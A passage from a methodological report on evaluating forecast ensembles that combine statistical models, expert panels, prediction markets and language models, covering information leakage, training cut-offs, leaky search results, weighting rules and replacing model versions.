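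The new ensemble's published forecasts for January 2020 to December 2022 could settle the question, but the live forecasts that roughly matched the pilot's backtest can't, because they came from the pilot itself. It would be best to compare the new ensemble with the pilot on the same months, since those years may have been harder or easier to forecast than 2016 to 2018.

### Scaling, missing values and revised data

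Information can also leak through calculations made before any model is fitted. Suppose a series averages 100 in the training period and 120 over the whole record, and a model assumes that it moves halfway back to its average each quarter. From a value of 110, the model forecasts 105 if the analyst uses the training average and 115 if the analyst uses the average of the whole record. The second forecast is higher because it uses later values that were not available at the time. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) warn in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for forecasting drug sales, that such calculations can leak information even when the split is chronological.

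Filling a gap in the data with the average of the values on either side lets later information into the forecast, because one of those values comes after the gap. Correcting an expert's bias with the average error from all survey rounds does the same, because those rounds include the test rounds.

To find this kind of leakage, the analyst can delete everything dated after a forecast origin and rerun the entire procedure. If the forecast from that origin changes by more than the model's randomness can explain, later data were affecting it. The analyst can fix this by calculating every average, scale and filled-in value only from data available at the origin.

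Removing data from after the forecast date doesn't undo later revisions to the data that remain. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which supplies the death counts for ViEWS, issues provisional monthly figures and replaces them with final ones once a year. In 2019, an error in the provisional data led ViEWS to raise its forecast risk of conflict in Ghana. The program has since corrected the error, so a backtest on the final data would not reproduce the false alarm.

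The VIEWS challenge used final figures for outcomes up to 2023 but provisional data for early 2024. Scores for the earlier years may therefore be slightly better than a model could achieve in live use.

Revisions can also change which component gets more weight. Suppose a model forecasts that next quarter's value will equal the latest one. Its squared error is 1 with final data, but the first published figures contain an additional error with a variance of 0.5, so its live squared error is 1.5. An expert, whose forecasts already reflect the poorer data, has a squared error of 1.2. Weighting by inverse squared error gives the model a weight of 0.55 based on the backtest, but only 0.44 based on its live error.

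The fix is again to give the model the figures as they stood at the forecast origin. To make this possible, Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose storing in every record both the date the event happened and the date the forecaster could have known about it.

### People who know what happened

Experts who already know the outcomes can't supply test forecasts, and language models exposed to text about the outcomes raise a similar problem. A less obvious error is to choose experts because their forecasts proved right, and then count those same forecasts in their record. If 100 people guess the outcomes of five events, each with even odds, about three will get all five right by chance. An analyst who recruits those three should start their records with the next question, or include everyone who answered the original five.

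Analysts' own knowledge is harder to remove. Someone who has lived through a pandemic may add a variable for epidemics to a model and then test the model on the pandemic years. Even if the model uses no data from after the forecast origin, the analyst added that variable because they knew what happened later.

Retrospective models have an advantage over live forecasts because their designers may already know the outcomes. *The geometry of conflict* compares its retrospective model with forecasts that VIEWS had issued live since January 2022. A lead over VIEWS in this test is therefore weaker evidence that the model forecasts better than the same lead would be if both forecasts had been live.

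### What the repairs cost

The simplest way to correct for selection is to add a fourth period, so that the analyst chooses the ensemble on one period and tests it on another. The 80-quarter calendar has 14 test forecasts. If the analyst uses the first five to choose an ensemble, the next three must be skipped while the outcomes arrive, which leaves six for the final test. Because those six overlap, they provide about as much information as two independent forecasts.

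The analyst can instead use **nested rolling evaluation**, repeating every choice at each forecast origin with only the outcomes known by then. In the 80-quarter calendar, the analyst starts at origin 40 with a default setting. From origin 44, when the first error is known, the analyst uses the setting with the best record so far and saves the resulting forecast. From origin 63, the analyst estimates the weights from the saved forecasts and the experts' recorded forecasts.

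No choice depends on a later outcome, and all 14 test forecasts remain available. With ten settings, this takes 370 fits per model if the analyst saves each setting's forecasts and reuses them at later origins. But every choice has to follow a fixed rule, because nobody can reconstruct how a redesign like that of ViEWS would have gone at each earlier date.

**Corrections for many comparisons.** Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, tests whether the best of many forecasts really beats a benchmark. It adjusts the score differences so that no forecast has a true lead, then repeatedly resamples them for all the forecasts together and records the largest average lead each time. The winner's actual lead has to be large compared with these recorded leads. In the example with 20 ensembles and 50 cases, it would need to be about 0.06, rather than the 0.04 that an ordinary test requires.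 Detecting a true lead of 0.02 would take about 840 cases instead of 441. The correction doesn't adjust the winner's score, which remains too good.

Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, tested five ways of combining estimates on four sets of software projects. Their benchmark was the estimate that had been best on the calibration data, since nobody could have known which would be best on the test data. After they corrected for all 20 comparisons, the only effect that survived was a loss of accuracy in the one dataset with a recorded human estimate. That estimate was much more accurate than the three models, and averaging all four equally raised the error from 0.239 to 0.455.

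**The reusable holdout.** Corrections like White's require a complete list of the forecasts compared, and they fail if the analyst used earlier test results to choose which forecasts to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this by limiting what the analyst can learn from the test data, or holdout. The analyst submits a forecast to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the forecast's average scores on the training and holdout data. If the two scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close; otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added.

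With enough data, this allows a very large number of checks. But the guarantee assumes independent cases and depends on the size of the holdout. With a few dozen dated forecasts, the noise would hide any realistic difference between ensembles.

Another of their results is more useful for small projects. If an analyst receives only *k* yes-or-no answers about the test data, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so the chance of a false positive rises by at most that factor. A colleague could keep the test outcomes and answer five questions such as whether an ensemble beats the simple average. A final test at the 0.1% level would then give a false positive at most 3.2% of the time. The stricter level more than doubles the number of cases needed to detect a given difference.

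The surest way to keep test data out of earlier stages is to publish the forecasts before the outcomes exist. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) describes an earlier ViEWS competition, which collected forecasts by September 2020 for October 2020 to March 2021. The competition also asked for forecasts of 2017 to 2019, but used the future months to distinguish real skill from a good fit to past data. PRIO (2024) reports that 13 teams had submitted forecasts to the later challenge by 23 June 2024. The main drawback of this approach is the time needed to observe enough outcomes. The challenge's organisers warned that a single year provides limited data and that scores vary considerably over time, so they also asked for forecasts of past years.

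| Repair | Main cost | With about 30 expert forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth period | Test cases and another gap | Leaves too few cases to test |
| Nested rolling evaluation | Computation, and a fixed rule for every choice | Possible if the rules are simple |
| Correction for many comparisons | About twice as many cases for 20 ensembles | Valid, but detects only large differences |
| Reusable holdout | A large set of independent cases | Only as a few yes-or-no answers |
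| Registered forecasts | Waiting for the outcomes | Possible |

With so few expert forecasts, avoiding selection is better than correcting for it. The analyst can tune the models on earlier years and choose one combination rule and one score before looking at any results. A nested evaluation then gives a provisional estimate of the ensemble's error while the analyst collects registered forecasts for a cleaner record. Registration adds little work for the experts, because their forecasts have to be recorded in advance anyway.

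## Language models as members of the ensemble

A language model can use news reports and other evidence that doesn't fit in a table, and it gives its reasons in words, as an expert does. Analysts can also rerun it at any time with chosen inputs, as they can a statistical model. They can put years of past questions to it in an afternoon, but its training text may include the outcomes, so this may not avoid the long wait for registered forecasts to resolve. Almost nobody can afford to retrain a large language model for every forecast origin, as an analyst would retrain a regression.

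Repeated runs of a language model also give different answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast separately, and a supervising copy then looks into their disagreements. On 498 questions, single runs had a Brier score of 0.118 and the average of ten runs had 0.114. The average of ten runs is in effect a different component from one run, so the analyst should use the same number of runs in calibration as in live use.

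### Training cut-offs and the calendar

Developers usually state a knowledge cut-off, the date on which a model's training text ends. The cut-off has to come before the forecast origin, not just before the outcome. Suppose the training text ends on 31 January 2025, and the analyst asks the model to forecast, as of 1 November 2024, an outcome on 1 May 2025. The text doesn't contain the outcome, but it contains three months of news that an expert answering on 1 November couldn't have seen.

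Stated cut-offs are also unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. They recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using the model's release date as a strict limit. The AIA report gives the cut-off of its main model, OpenAI's o3, as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Its earliest questions date from July 2024, so the margin is either less than two months or nine months.

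Suppose an analyst is working on 1 December 2026 with a model whose stated cut-off is 31 January 2025. With a one-month buffer, the first usable origin is 1 March 2025. A new set of questions opens on the first of each month, and every question takes six months to resolve.

| Use | Origins | Outcomes | Sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | March–August 2025 | September 2025–February 2026 | 6 |
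| Gap | September 2025–January 2026 | March–July 2026 | 5 |
| Test | February–June 2026 | August–December 2026 | 5 |

The gap follows the same rule as in the 80-quarter calendar. A later cut-off quickly uses up what is left.

| Stated cut-off | First usable origin | Sets with known outcomes | Sets left for calibration and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | March 2025 | 16 | 11 |
| 31 July 2025 | September 2025 | 10 | 5 |
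| 31 December 2025 | February 2026 | 5 | 0 |

The cut-off must be at least 13 months old to leave one set for calibration and one for testing. If the developer released the first model in August 2025, using the release date as the limit leaves that model with only as many sets as the model in the second row. Paleka and colleagues point out that the usable period after the cut-off is getting shorter, because developers now release models sooner after it and replace them faster. Questions that resolve in a month would provide more sets, but a model that forecasts well one month ahead may not forecast well six months ahead.

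The cut-off also limits the use of expert records. Even if an expert panel has answered questions since 2015, only its forecasts from March 2025 onwards can help set its weight relative to this model.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting systems give the model a search engine, because its training text is out of date. In a backtest, the analyst has to restrict the search to pages that existed at the forecast origin. Date filters do this badly because publishers update pages without changing the publication date, and old pages carry sidebars with current news. Even a correctly dated page can hint at later events if the search engine ranks it highly because of them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

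Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured how much this matters. Starting in September 2026, they saved what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions that were still open. After the markets settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of them, using each service's date filter where it had a suitable one. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from both sets of results.

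| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row comes mostly from facts that were already public and from false alarms by the language model that checked for leaks. The market price scored 0.176 on the whole batch. If it scored the same on these 60 questions, inverse-error weighting would give the model a weight of 0.44 based on the saved results and 0.69 based on the filtered Exa results.

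Alur and colleagues reply to this concern with a much lower estimate for their own system, in which 1.65% of search results contained later information. Removing the results that an automated judge flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, in their manual audit of 502 search records, the judge caught 16 leaks and missed nine, so some leaks probably remained after the filtering. The two studies' leak rates also aren't directly comparable, because Tao and colleagues searched for the latest news on events that were about to happen.

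The amount of leakage also depends on the model. Alur and colleagues replaced o3 with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.108 on their market questions, better than any other model they tried. But they found that 17% of its searches had revealed later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and they call the result a mirage.

The best protection is to save the search results, with the date of each search, whenever the ensemble makes a live forecast. An analyst can then give a later model the same evidence.

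### Questions that give away their answers

The way past questions are selected can reveal their outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question had an answer by 2025 can deduce the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

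Experts who answered at the time couldn't have used this clue, so it favours the language model in a mixed ensemble. The analyst can fix this by keeping only questions for which they could by now have confirmed the answer, whatever it was.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it was right 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

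Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that these flaws inflated any published result, but the flaws are still a reason to distrust a backtest whose designers haven't ruled them out.

### Combining a language model with market prices

Alur and colleagues combined their system with prediction-market prices on two sets of questions. They regressed the outcomes on the two forecasts, with non-negative weights that summed to one. They scored the ensemble by leaving out one question at a time and estimating the weights from the rest.

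| Questions | Weight on the system | Weight on the market | Brier score, system | Brier score, market | Brier score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 on 322 heavily traded markets | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

The second row is more interesting because adding the less accurate forecast improved the more accurate one. The first row provides little evidence about whether markets add information, because the system had apparently already seen the market price. Elsewhere in the report, the system's score on those questions is 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it.

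These figures also show how equal weights would have done. If two forecasts have Brier scores *B*₁ and *B*₂, and *D* is the mean squared difference between their probabilities, the Bates and Granger weight on the first becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{B_1-B_2}{2D}.$$

For the second set, a weight of 0.33 implies that *D* is about 0.045. Equal weights would then have scored (*B*₁ + *B*₂)/2 − *D*/4, or about 0.107. For the first set they would have scored 0.079, the same as the estimated weights. Estimating the weights therefore gained almost nothing on either set.

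The evaluation also ignored time order, and all 322 markets settled between 2 April and 23 May 2025, so it can't show whether weights learned in spring would work in autumn. Selecting markets by settlement date may have introduced the problem illustrated by Queen Elizabeth's birthday. A market on whether something will happen by December would usually be in the set only if the event had already happened by May.

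Tao and colleagues found no benefit from mixing forecasts on their 2026 questions. The market alone scored 0.176, and even a blend weighted towards the market did worse. Averaging the models' forecasts was no better than using the best single model. They attribute the models' larger misses mainly to public information that the searches hadn't found. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market probability of more than 50,000 was 99%. The models in this study received the results of a fixed set of searches, whereas the AIA system chose its own, which might explain part of the difference.

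### A larger mixed ensemble

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) is the study closest to the ensembles in this report. It combined forecasts from four language models with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The language models couldn't search the web or see the other forecasts, and their stated cut-offs were at least 31 days before each forecast origin.

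For each question, Tiwari and colleagues estimated the weights using only questions whose outcomes were already known. They estimated one set of weights from all sources and another from the question's source, such as Polymarket. If that source had *n* resolved questions, its weights counted for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the final weights, and the weights from all sources counted for the rest. Until 150 questions had resolved in total, they left the outside forecast unchanged.

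The best language model alone scored 0.0946, much worse than the outside forecasts' 0.0757 after correction for bias. The ensemble scored 0.0732, a 3.4% improvement on the outside forecasts. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also concludes from other work that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the ensemble already has.

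The gain depended on the outside forecast. It was close to zero for Polymarket. Among the crowds, it was largest for INFER, where the score fell from 0.0716 to 0.0668. For 520 questions with statistical forecasts, the score fell from 0.174 to 0.169. The language models' combined weight averaged 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 for those with the most.

In a separate experiment, Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the outside forecast before asking for their own. The models' scores improved, but the most that an ensemble could gain from them fell by about half. This is the same double counting that occurs when an expert has seen the statistical model's forecast.

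They also held out a test period, which began on 26 February 2026 after an eight-week gap. On its 1,173 questions the gain was 0.0023 (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0049), about the same as before, but the test was too short to confirm it. Judging by the width of the interval, an 80% chance of detecting the earlier gain would have required about 2,600 questions. The language models were also older, with cut-offs in 2023 and 2024.

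### Results on questions that were still open

*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids leaked outcomes by using only questions that are unresolved when a forecaster submits its answers. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them overall (*p* = 0.41) and ranked above their median on market questions.

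Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the study compares improving systems with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A more important objection for an ensemble is that a system that mostly copies the market price can rank highly on ForecastBench and add nothing to an ensemble that already includes that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received with the questions. As of 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after correction for 527 tests.

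Metaculus runs a live contest in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead is far from significant. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so averaging every available model is a poor default.

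Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. If a model and a panel are equally accurate, equal weights are best.

### When a new version replaces the old one

An ensemble's language model may be replaced several times before a set of long-term questions resolves. The new version has no record, and the old version's record may understate the new one's accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a model from October 2024 scored 0.117 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and one run a year later scored 0.102.

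Suppose these are the old and new versions of the model in an ensemble, the human panel scores 0.085, and the mean squared difference between the model's and the panel's forecasts is 0.045 for both versions. The best weight on the model then rises from 0.14 to 0.31. The analyst can keep the old weight, start again at equal weights, or estimate a new weight by running the new version on recent questions.

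| Option | Weight on the new version | Expected Brier score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow the old weight | 0.14 | 0.0819 | The new version is as accurate as the old one and differs from the panel in the same way |
| Start at equal weights | 0.50 | 0.0823 | Model and panel are about equally accurate |
| Rerun on 50 independent questions | About 0.31 | 0.0823 | Nothing leaks, and future questions resemble these |
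| Rerun on 150 independent questions | About 0.31 | 0.0812 | The same |
| Panel alone | 0 | 0.0850 | The new version adds nothing |

The best possible score is 0.0806, so any of the first four options gets most of the benefit. Rerunning scores better than the borrowed weight once there are about 64 independent questions. A larger jump in accuracy would change how the options rank. If the new version were as accurate as the panel, equal weights would be exactly right and the old weight would add 0.006 to the Brier score.

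Rerunning is the only option that uses evidence about the new version, but the new version's later cut-off may rule out most of the recent questions. Leakage can also make a new version look better than it is, as it did with gpt-oss-120b. Using saved search results removes one source of leakage, but the new version may still know the outcomes. To check, the analyst can ask it the same questions without search results. Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after their questions had settled. It scored 0.266, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so there was no sign that it knew the outcomes.

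A sensible compromise is to start from the old weight and move towards the new estimate as outcomes arrive. Forecasters can adapt the rule that Tiwari and colleagues used for sources with few questions by replacing the common weight with the old one. The rule's constant is 50, so the weight would be halfway between the old weight and the new estimate after 50 resolved questions. The ideal constant in the example above would be 64, but this makes little difference.

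Before any outcome is known, the analyst can compare the old and new versions of a model by running both on the same open questions. If their probabilities are nearly identical, the new version can safely be given the old one's weight. If they differ a lot, the new version needs its own track record, and the old one is worth running alongside it for as long as the developer allows.

Changes to the tools a language model uses can matter as much as a new version of the model. Tao and colleagues found that switching the search service changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models they compared on the same evidence differed by only 0.027. Corrections to a language model's probabilities can also go out of date when the model changes, as they can when an analyst retrains a statistical model. Because language models tend to be too cautious, Alur and colleagues move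 their system's probabilities away from 50%, so that 60% becomes 67%. A less cautious version would need a smaller adjustment.
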